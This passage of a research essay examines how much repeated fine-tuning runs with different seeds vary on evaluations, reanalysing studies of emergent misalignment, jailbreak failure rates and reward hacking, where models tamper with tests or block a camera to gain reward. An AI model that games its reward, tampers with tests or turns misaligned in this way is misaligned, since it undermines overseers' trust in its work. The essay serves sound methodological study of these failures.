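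Another twenty-four runs used the same seed, so they shared initial weights, data order and training noise, and differed only through rounding in parallel hardware. Their final weights were about 5–6% apart, but the standard deviation between the runs' average scores was just 0.047. If each of these networks was also scored ten times, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.038. Networks with different weights can thus behave almost identically on a measure, and the run term comes from the random choices that the seed controls.

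Fixing only some of these choices hides part of the variation. The standard deviation between runs was 0.294 when only the initial weights varied and 0.221 when only the data order varied. The largest single source was the noise that training this kind of image model adds at every step, which ordinary language model fine-tuning doesn't have. Larger networks and longer training didn't reliably shrink the spread, which stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average score. These results cover one family of image generators and one metric, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge, and the size of the run term in a language model experiment could be quite different.

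Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to fine-tune language models to reason in Greek. They interpreted differences in accuracy between their datasets and training methods for several weeks, then retrained one configuration with two new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. They would normally have reported an error bar of ±3.4 points, which accounts for the choice of 1,000 test questions.

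Three runs give only a very rough estimate of R. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points. They may well not be, since two of the runs nearly agree and the third collapsed. Still, the three runs revealed a problem that 1,000 questions had not.

### Could the seeds differ only on the test set?

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, makes the best argument for worrying less about seeds. A score is an average over particular test items, and two equally good models will get different items wrong. Scores on a small test set may therefore differ between seeds even though the seed makes almost no difference to performance on new data.

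Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by more than a point. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the other networks on the second half, so choosing a seed by its accuracy on one half barely improved accuracy on the other.

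Across training seeds, whether a network classifies one borderline image correctly is almost independent of whether it classifies another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Over thousands of such images, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but not entirely.

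Jordan proves that for a test set of n items, the expected variance of the score between seeds is

(1 − 1/n) × true variance + (1/n) × average variance on a single item

The true variance is R. On a single item, the variance between runs is R + X, because it includes both the run's general quality and its peculiarities on that item. Substituting these values gives R + X/n, the same two terms that the decomposition above gives for one run with n prompts. S is zero here because a classifier gives one fixed answer per image. Jordan claims that X/n accounts for most of what people call seed variation and that R is close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, so only about 5% of the variance on the test set came from real differences between runs.

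If alignment measures behave like this, a researcher with one run can do much better by writing more prompts. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions would not help, because it leaves X/8 unchanged. But a few hundred varied prompts would reduce the interaction term to almost nothing, and if R is also tiny, a single run would represent its recipe well.

Jordan found that real differences between training runs explained most of the variation in test accuracy in some settings but not in others. Across 1,000 runs fine-tuning the language model BERT-base to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation was real. Jordan attributes this to unstable training but doesn't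 try to explain the instability.

Short training is another exception. After four passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 64, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points on the test set, and the true one was 0.52. But the BERT fine-tuning runs made only three passes, and BERT-base was stable, so short fine-tuning isn't always unreliable.

The most important exception for alignment research is a test that differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and found a true standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, the same classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.257 points, or 58 times as much variance. Experiments on emergent misalignment also test models, by design, on something unlike their training data. Training on insecure code doesn't directly determine how a model should answer a question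 about its one wish, so runs with different seeds could easily produce similar code but different answers to that question.

The fine-tuning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos also look like an exception. For a simple average over 1,000 questions with about 77% accuracy, if chance affected each question independently, the standard deviation would be at most about 1.3 points. Their score averages three subtests, so this limit is only approximate, but the observed 4.4 points is far above it. The failures also came in groups. In the run that collapsed, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. In one of their arms, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. Such a shift affects a whole class of questions at once, so adding more questions of the same kind won't average it away.

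Jordan's argument therefore holds when training is stable, the test resembles the training data, and the test has many varied items. The argument is also a good reason not to treat the spread between seeds on eight questions as an estimate of R, because that spread includes X/8.

Jordan's formula doesn't eliminate the need for repeated runs. For tasks with two possible answers, it predicts the variance between seeds from a single run as the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. It is very accurate across 511 such tasks. But the full formula also includes the true variance, which Jordan drops because thousands of runs on CIFAR-10 had shown it to be small. Someone with a single run of a new recipe can't know whether it is small for that recipe.

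### What Miller's error bars cover

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* deals with the evaluation of models that already exist. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and the other from the randomness of the model's answers to them. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance is

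(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Answering each question several times reduces only the second part of the variance, so the benefit soon levels off. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, six reduce it by five ninths, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against pooling the answers as if each were an independent observation. That warning applies to a study that asks eight questions 100 times each.

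For a single trained model, the variance between questions is P + X, because the model's peculiarities on each question contribute to the differences between questions. With Q questions and M answers each, Miller's variance is therefore (P + X)/Q + S/(QM). This is the earlier formula for J = 1 without R. Omitting R is correct if the claim is only about that model.

Extra samples are worth collecting in that situation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. When a researcher compares two models' overall scores on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

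In the introduction, however, Miller offers the method for testing hypotheses about "competing models, competing hyperparameters, and competing prompts". If the hyperparameters are training settings, a claim about them is a claim about training recipes, but the interval covers only the two models that were trained. Miller's formula for planning a study has the same limit, because it doesn't include the number of training runs. In a typical case, the formula requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power.

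For comparisons, Miller recommends a paired version of the method, which computes the difference between the two models on each question and measures how much those differences vary across questions. If both models come from the same recipe, the variance of the difference between their average scores is 2R + 2X/Q + 2S/(QM). The variation across questions captures the last two terms but not the first, because a deviation that raises one model's rate equally on every question shifts all the differences by the same amount.

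The paired test accounts for Jordan's item-level noise, but whether it can support a claim about a recipe depends on R. With the illustrative values used above, 80 prompts and 10 outputs per prompt, the paired standard error is 2.2 points. If the between-run standard deviation is 0.5 points, the test wrongly rejects about 6% of the time, which is close enough to 5%. If it is 5 points, the true standard error is 7.4 points and the test wrongly rejects 56% of the time.

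According to Wang, the random draws that produce an answer affect each question separately, while a training seed can affect many questions together. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, using a question-by-question test, and found significant differences more often than chance would predict on NQ but less often on HellaSwag. Wang therefore argues for checking each benchmark rather than adopting seed variation as a universal standard for significance. For a claim about a training recipe, this check requires repeated training runs.

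## Measured differences between repeated fine-tuning runs

Few alignment researchers have trained the same recipe several times and published the spread in results. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that result depends on the random seed, and is the most direct test of this kind on a safety measure.

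One study fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 questions with answers, and none of the questions were related to safety. Each combination of model and dataset was trained with five seeds, and a checkpoint was saved after each of five passes through the data. Every checkpoint then answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, where refusal is the only safe response. The harmfulness score is the fraction of requests that the model fulfilled, according to a judge model.

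Llama trained on Dolly for four passes had the widest gap, scoring 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fraser and colleagues report these scores for answers sampled at temperature 0.7, so the gap combines differences between the runs with sampling randomness.

At a true score of about 0.775, sampling 440 answers gives one model's score a standard error of at most 2.0 points. The best and worst of five identical models would differ by 4.6 points on average, and by 9 points or more about 1% of the time. But the observed 9-point gap was the widest of twenty (four combinations at five checkpoints each). If the twenty gaps were independent, sampling alone would produce at least one that large roughly one time in five. The 9-point gap is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between training runs than it looks.

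Two facts suggest that the seeds mattered anyway. First, the 2.0-point figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. In practice, models refuse some requests almost every time and fulfil others almost every time, and such requests add little noise. Second, the scores also varied between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling plays no part. A 9-point range among five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, close to the 5 points assumed in the earlier examples, but this is the most extreme case and the typical spread must be smaller.

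The main finding, that fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful, still held in all four combinations. Llama was also much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on human-written answers to the same questions, and this difference held up over five seeds.

Smaller effects were less consistent across seeds. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges of the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have concluded the opposite.

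The result also didn't hold for every model. Five GPT-4o-mini models trained on Alpaca varied a lot but were safer on average than the original. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. The Dolly run on GPT-4o-mini cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for Alpaca, and they didn't repeat it.

*SHARD* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to be both safe and helpful, reports results for several seeds in an appendix on "Multi-Seed Sampling Variance", but these seeds control only the sampling. Here too, retraining every model was too expensive, so the researchers kept the trained adapters fixed and generated five answers to each of 50 prompts for two of their seven models. The scores varied little. This is useful evidence about those two adapters, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't replace retraining.

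### Style training in a Korean model

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples to give short Korean answers in plain prose instead of long lists. To look for side effects, Han tested the models on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. It includes 8,139 ambiguous questions whose context doesn't say which person did something, so the correct answer is "unknown". The original model gave the stereotyped answer to 16.0% of them.

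After style training, the rate rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points with three different seeds. Only the first increase had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and these intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not the choice of seed. The average increase is 0.82 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.7 when we treat the three runs as the observations. Measuring one model twice in the same session changed its rate by only 0.01 points, so the differences between seeds came from training and not from the test.

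Comparing the style-trained models with other fine-tuned models gives better evidence. Han trained three more arms on the same 519 prompts and changed only the answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each run changed the share of ambiguous questions on which the model named someone instead of answering "unknown".

| Answers used for training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
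| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
| Long answers cut off at the short length | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
| Short rewritten answers (the style arm) | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short answers that keep doubts and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

The style arm and the long-answer arm differ by 2.3 points on average, and their ranges are far apart. A t-test on the six runs gives a p-value of about 0.001, or about 0.01 when allowing for unequal variances. This is decent evidence that the form of the training answers matters, even though the effect of a single style run was uncertain.

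With only one seed for the last arm, Han would have reported a small decrease, a clear increase or a large decrease, depending on the seed. That arm's standard deviation is about 18 times that of the long-answer arm. If the two arms had the same spread and the runs were normally distributed, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time, or about 4% after allowing for the six pairs of arms we could have picked. The between-run variance can thus change a lot when only the text of the answers changes, so the spread measured on one arm isn't a reliable estimate of the spread on another.

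The variation between runs can also change between stages of training. Han gave the style-trained model safety training on pairs of better and worse answers, and repeated this stage with two new seeds. Across the three runs, the rate of stereotyped answers varied by 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on how unreadable answers are counted. For the style stage, it varied by 0.7 points. The share of unreadable answers was 1.8% in the original run and 7.2% and 9.3% in the new ones.

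Han used these seed ranges to interpret a 4.8-point difference between two models that had received safety and compliance training in opposite orders. The difference is seven times the seed range of the style stage but only about three times that of the safety stage, the more relevant stage. Because there was only one run per order, Han does not claim that the order caused the difference.

### Two studies of accuracy

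Two other studies from 2026 measured accuracy instead of safety or bias, so they are evidence about the variance of fine-tuning but not about the variance of any alignment measure.

The Greek reasoning model that scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 with three seeds is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. About 4 billion of its roughly 36 billion parameters are active at a time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't know whether this design makes the results vary more.

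The bad run scored 35.6 on logic, one of the three subtests, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other runs. This accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points by which its average fell short. Because of the repeated runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one finding, a 6.9-point difference related to a second phase of training. It is smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

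Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for a competition in which a model is given a photograph and three statements and must pick the true one. They trained it on datasets of different sizes, always with seed 42. Its error rate on 1,000 test items was 4.9% after 2,000 training examples, 3.9% after 2,348 and 3.5% after 2,600. The first improvement was statistically significant (95% interval 0.1 to 2.0 points).

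They then trained three new models at each size. The average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03% and 4.07%, so the apparent benefit of more data disappeared. The original model trained on 2,000 examples had a high error rate by chance, since the new seeds gave 3.9%, 3.9% and 4.1% at that size.

The standard deviation between the new seeds was at most 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single score on 1,000 items. This variation was still enough to mislead because the supposed improvement was also small. It was too small to cast doubt on the larger claim that fine-tuning beats prompting, since all sixteen fine-tuned models had error rates between 3.5% and 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the best prompt.

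### What barely changed

The three Greek runs agreed well on other measures. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that the language measure was already at its maximum and had little room to vary, so length is better evidence of stability. Models trained with the same recipe can therefore be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another.

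A quick follow-up to an analysis of emergent misalignment gave a reassuring result. In the original analysis, a researcher used one run per model to look for internal features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept) that change when a model learns to give bad medical advice. In the follow-up, the same researcher fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model with three seeds each and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run.

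For Llama, 145 features appeared on all three lists, including all ten that the original analysis had linked to misalignment. For Qwen, 158 features appeared on all three. Nine of Qwen's ten misalignment-related features were on at least two lists, but only five were on all three. The cut-off at 200 is arbitrary, so the researcher also checked whether the top 100 features of one run were among the top 200 of the others, and 93% to 100% of them were.

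This makes it unlikely that the original features were artifacts of one seed, especially for Llama. It doesn't show how much the misalignment rate varies, because the same feature can change by different amounts across runs and still appear on every list.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each, and also trained each model on the other's instruction data. Bias scores varied little between seeds, though slightly more than factual knowledge did. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Seed noise therefore seems fairly unlikely to change a broad comparison between these two pretrained models, though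 it might explain a small change in one bias.

The largest of these studies found both stability and variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small pretrained models the same safety training, with two seeds each. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. Models that differed only in the safety-training seed failed on nearly the same prompts. After correction for sampling noise, their per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.984.

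But a correlation doesn't show whether one model fails slightly more often than another on every prompt. Chang and colleagues also examined each model's overall failure rate. The safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in that rate across the 150 models (interval 11% to 37%).

This finding makes it less likely that differences between seeds will cancel out over a long list of prompts. In Jordan's image classifiers, runs got different items wrong but had nearly the same true accuracy. Here the runs fail on nearly the same items, so the interaction between run and prompt is small, and averaging over more than 3,000 prompts makes its contribution smaller still. The variance due to the safety-training seed must therefore be mostly real between-run variance, which additional prompts can't reduce. The differences between runs may still be modest in percentage points, since 19% is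 only a share of the total variance.

### Reinforcement learning

Repeated runs would be especially valuable in studies of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task, but many such experiments use one seed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces an experiment in which an agent in a small simulated world can gain extra reward by blocking a camera. It reports no reward hacking in its new variants, but most of the results come from single runs, and training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment. The paper notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack the reward, and that the software can give different results even when the seed is fixed.

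Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in a setting where it could also pass by tampering with the tests. They penalized the reward using the score of a monitor that read the model's internal activity. Strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. These ranges are so far apart that seed noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The confidence intervals for the monitor's accuracy account for the choice of test problems but not for variation from training.

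Single runs would be much less informative about a penalty that worked only some of the time. Suppose 70% of runs learn to hack without a penalty and 20% do with it. A researcher who trains one model each way has a 56% chance of seeing the expected pattern, in which only the model trained without the penalty hacks. There is a 14% chance that both models will hack, which would make the penalty look useless.

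Even ten runs per arm might be too few to show whether the penalty affects hacking. If seven of ten models trained without the penalty hacked, and two of ten trained with it did, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of 0.07. Researchers should also report each run separately, because the same average cheating rate could come from a recipe that always produces a moderately dishonest model or from one that occasionally produces a very dishonest model.

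### Why runs differ

Well before the current alignment experiments, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020). They separated the effects of data order and initial weights, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variance between runs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The training data allowed the copies to learn different rules that worked about equally well on ordinary sentences. Training on insecure code may similarly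 allow repeated runs to produce models that answer unrelated questions differently.

*Data order.* Each update builds on the earlier ones, so training on the same examples in a different order produces a different model. Most recipes also lower the learning rate towards the end, which gives late examples smaller updates. In the jailbreak study, the safety-training seed controlled only the order of the examples, so order alone can change how often a model fails.

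*Adapter initialisation.* LoRA adds a correction BA to a weight matrix. B starts at zero and is a factor in the gradient for A, so only B changes at the first step. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the first correction under plain gradient descent is proportional to −GAᵀA, whereas full fine-tuning would move along −G. LoRA's first step therefore uses only the part of G that lies in the directions spanned by A's rows. At rank 8, there are eight such directions among thousands, and a new seed gives a different eight. A starts to change at the next step, so later updates are not confined to the initial directions.

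Han set a seed for the data order but not for the initial values of A. Both still varied between runs, but nobody can reproduce any run exactly from its seed.

Many measures score the model's choice among a few options, so a slight shift in its inclination can change many answers at once. The Greek logic test asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In the arm that stopped recognising most true statements after a change of seed, the model answered "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two classes stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability.

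The Korean results fit this explanation. The rate of stereotyped answers is the share of questions on which the model names someone, multiplied by the share of those answers that are stereotyped. In the unstable arm, changes in how often the model named someone contributed −0.55, +1.47 and −2.17 points to the stereotype rate, while changes in the share of those answers that were stereotyped contributed only 0.15, 0.09 and 0.27. Han suggests that the training answers may have encouraged the model both to commit to an answer, because they were short, and to abstain, because they were hedged. This arm also had the highest error on held-out training data. Han's explanation is plausible, but three runs can't confirm it.

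Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop. If a model happens to find a way to cheat that works, training rewards the cheating and makes it more common, which produces more cheating to reward. A run that doesn't find the cheat early may instead get better at the real task. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore produce models that behave very differently.

### Estimating a spread from three runs

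Most of these studies used three seeds, which is enough to discover that runs differ but not to measure by how much. The estimate of a standard deviation depends on how far the runs lie from their own average. Those distances must sum to zero, so three runs provide only two independent pieces of information. If the true scores are normally distributed and s is the standard deviation measured from J runs, the 95% interval for the true value runs from

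s × √[(J − 1)/b] to s × √[(J − 1)/a]

where a and b are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, a is 0.051 and b is 7.38, so the interval runs from about half the measured value to more than six times that value. The table applies the formula to the 4.4 points measured in the Greek study.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, if the measured one is 4.4 points |
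|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 to 140 |
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

With two runs, the upper limit on the spread between runs is larger than the test's whole scale. A study of emergent misalignment in twelve models used two seeds per model, so its results show very little about how much any one model varies between runs.

With three runs, the measured standard deviation is less than half the true one 22% of the time, so close agreement between them can easily be falsely reassuring. The three long-answer runs in the Korean study, for example, were all within 0.21 points of each other, with a measured standard deviation of 0.12 points, but the upper limit for their true standard deviation is 0.76 points, six times as large.

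The formula also assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful for recipes that sometimes collapse. If one run in five collapses, a set of three runs will include no collapses 51% of the time, and a set of five will include none 33% of the time. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of how common collapses are. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three scores about 8 points low, but with one bad run out of three, the 95% interval for the true frequency is 1% to 91%.

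## Emergent misalignment in twelve models with two seeds each

Most studies of emergent misalignment train each model once. Schreiber and Goldstein, whose GPT-4o results were discussed earlier, trained nearly all of their twelve open models with two seeds and collected over a million outputs. Their study shows how far many outputs can make up for few runs.

The models belong to four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS) and have between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. For each model and seed, Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy saw 5,400 examples once, in batches of 128, so training took only 43 updates. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described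 confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect of insecure code as a delta, the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive delta means the insecure copy behaved worse. For each seed, they tested the delta with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally variable. They treated up to 720 completions per copy as independent observations. Since each seed had one run per arm, the test could only show whether those two trained models differed.

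They called emergent misalignment consistent if the delta was significant on both seeds and inconsistent if it was significant on one:

- *Consistent:* DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.
- *Inconsistent:* Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base.
- *No effect:* six other models.
- *One seed missing:* Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect on the seed it had.

They concluded that emergent misalignment is "far from universal", since only 2 of 12 open models (17%) showed it consistently. They found the same two models when they compared the share of low-scoring completions instead of the averages, and when they corrected for running 23 tests. But both checks reuse the same completions from the same trained models, so they can't show what would have happened with another seed.

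### The same results with the run as the unit

If the claim is about a recipe, each seed counts as one observation, the delta between its two copies. DeepSeek-V3.1 has deltas of 3.06 and 4.42, which average 3.74. With two observations, the standard error is half the gap between them, here 0.68, so t is 5.5. That would be highly significant in a large sample, but here there is only one degree of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.11. The output-level tests gave p below 0.001 for each seed.

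The table repeats this calculation for every model with two seeds. The paper gives three of these averages and none of the p-values, but all of them can be calculated from the deltas it lists.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Average | p, using the model's own spread | p, using the pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 | 3.74 | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
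| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06 | 1.53 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29 | 1.82 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.18 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 | +0.24 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
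| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 | +0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

A test on two observations is almost useless here. It is significant at the 5% level only if t exceeds 12.7, so the two seeds' deltas must differ by less than about a sixth of their average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes closer to significance than DeepSeek-V3.1, even though its average effect is about one nineteenth as large, because its two deltas happened to be close together.

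We can estimate the spread between seeds better by using all eleven models. Each model's variance is half the squared gap between its two seeds. Averaging these variances and taking the square root gives a pooled standard deviation of 0.53 points, with eleven degrees of freedom instead of one. The standard error of a two-seed average is then 0.53/√2 = 0.38, and t for DeepSeek-V3.1 is about 10. Its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 4.6 points, compared with −4.9 to 12.4 using only its own two seeds.

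Pooling assumes that the delta varies between seeds by the same amount in every model, which is doubtful. In Han's Korean study, changing only the text of the training answers changed the spread enormously, and a 671-billion-parameter model may well vary more than an 8-billion-parameter one. The assumption hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose average of 3.74 would stay significant unless its true standard deviation reached about 2.7 points, five times the pooled value. It matters more for Qwen3-235B, whose result would lose significance at a standard deviation of 0.8. Partial pooling, which gives some weight to each model's own spread, would be a reasonable compromise.

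The assumption is clearly false for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and GPT-OSS-20B. We can calculate the standard error from a delta and its p-value. On seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a delta of 1.34 with p = 0.205, which corresponds to 1.27 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.06 points. The same calculation gives about 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. Sampling noise alone is therefore about twice the pooled standard deviation in these two models, and their p-values in the last column are too small. GPT-OSS-20B's apparent improvement after fine-tuning on insecure code is probably not real, because its average delta of −0.97 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero even before we allow for differences between runs.

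Those standard errors are too large for 720 completions per copy. Scores from 0 to 10 can't have a standard deviation above 5, so the standard error of a delta is at most 0.26 with 720 completions on each side. A standard error of 1.06 means that at least one copy had no more than about 45 usable completions, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions that the judge labelled as code. If so, a model that usually answered with code got its alignment score from the few sentences it finished in words, which may not be typical of its behaviour.

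### Significance on one seed only

The paper calls three models inconsistent, but their seeds may have given similar results, since a significant delta and a non-significant one can be close together. Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest case, because its seed-100 delta missed the threshold with p = 0.051. If p had been 0.049, the paper would have counted three consistent models instead of two.

To find out whether two seeds differ, we have to test the difference between their deltas. A delta of 0.99 with p = 0.051 has a standard error of about 0.51. The paper gives the other seed's p-value only as below 0.001, so we assume it has the same standard error. The difference of 1.07 points then has a standard error of √(0.51² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.72 and a z of 1.5, which isn't significant. Here are the results for the three inconsistent models and one that Schreiber and Goldstein classed as showing no effect.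 For Qwen3-30B-Base, as for Llama-3.1-70B, we assume that both seeds have the same standard error.

| Model | Difference between seeds | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.005 |

None of the inconsistent models shows a clear difference between its seeds. The seeds disagree most clearly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where the insecure copy scored worse than the secure copy on one seed (+0.33, p = 0.057) and better on the other (−0.37, p = 0.038). The second delta is significant, but it didn't count as emergent misalignment because the insecure copy did better. The average delta is almost exactly zero, so "no effect" describes the average fairly, but this model also provides the best evidence that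 the seed changes the outcome.

Even that evidence is modest, because multiplying the p-value by eleven, the number of seed pairs examined, gives about 0.05. For nine of the eleven models, we can recover the standard errors or assume that both seeds had the same one. Across these nine models, the seed differences are slightly larger than sampling noise would produce (p of about 0.05), but without Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct they are no larger than expected (p of about 0.33). Runs of the other models may still differ, since the study would miss all but large differences, especially in models with few usable completions.

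The consistent and inconsistent labels depend heavily on statistical power. Suppose insecure code makes a model worse by the same amount on every seed, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The model will be labelled consistent 25% of the time, inconsistent 50% of the time and unaffected 25% of the time. If the consistent label requires a significant result on every seed, adding seeds makes it less likely. With 80% power per test, the same stable effect would be labelled consistent 64% of the time with two seeds, but only 33% of the time with five.

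Low power also weakens the six negative results, some more than others. If GPT-OSS-20B had the same true effect as Qwen3-235B, about 1.1 points, a test on one seed would have detected it only about 18% of the time. The negative result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is better supported, since its standard errors are about 0.21 per seed and its average effect has a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5 points. The interval doesn't include variation between runs, but an effect as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's is still very unlikely.

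So the 17% is a poor estimate of how common emergent misalignment is. When tested with the pooled spread, Llama-3.1-70B has a larger and more significant average effect than Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B is counted in the total. The data do support the weaker claim that the effect is large in some models and small or absent in others.

### When is a checkpoint safe?

Schreiber and Goldstein titled their paper *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* because they think models learn to write insecure code first and become broadly misaligned only if training continues. They tested the secure and insecure copies at checkpoints throughout training. For each of the seven model and seed combinations with significant misalignment, they took the latest checkpoint with p of at least 0.05 as the safe one and measured how much of the final model's insecure-coding skill that checkpoint already had.

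The seven safe checkpoints had 93% of the skill on average, and five of them (71%) had at least 90%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40 on both seeds, with 93% and 100% of the skill. If this result holds up, it is useful because stopping early requires no extra training.

But a p-value of 0.05 or more doesn't show that two models are equally aligned, because the researchers may have sampled too few outputs to detect a difference. The next table assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 3 points in each copy and that the insecure copy at some checkpoint is truly half a point worse.

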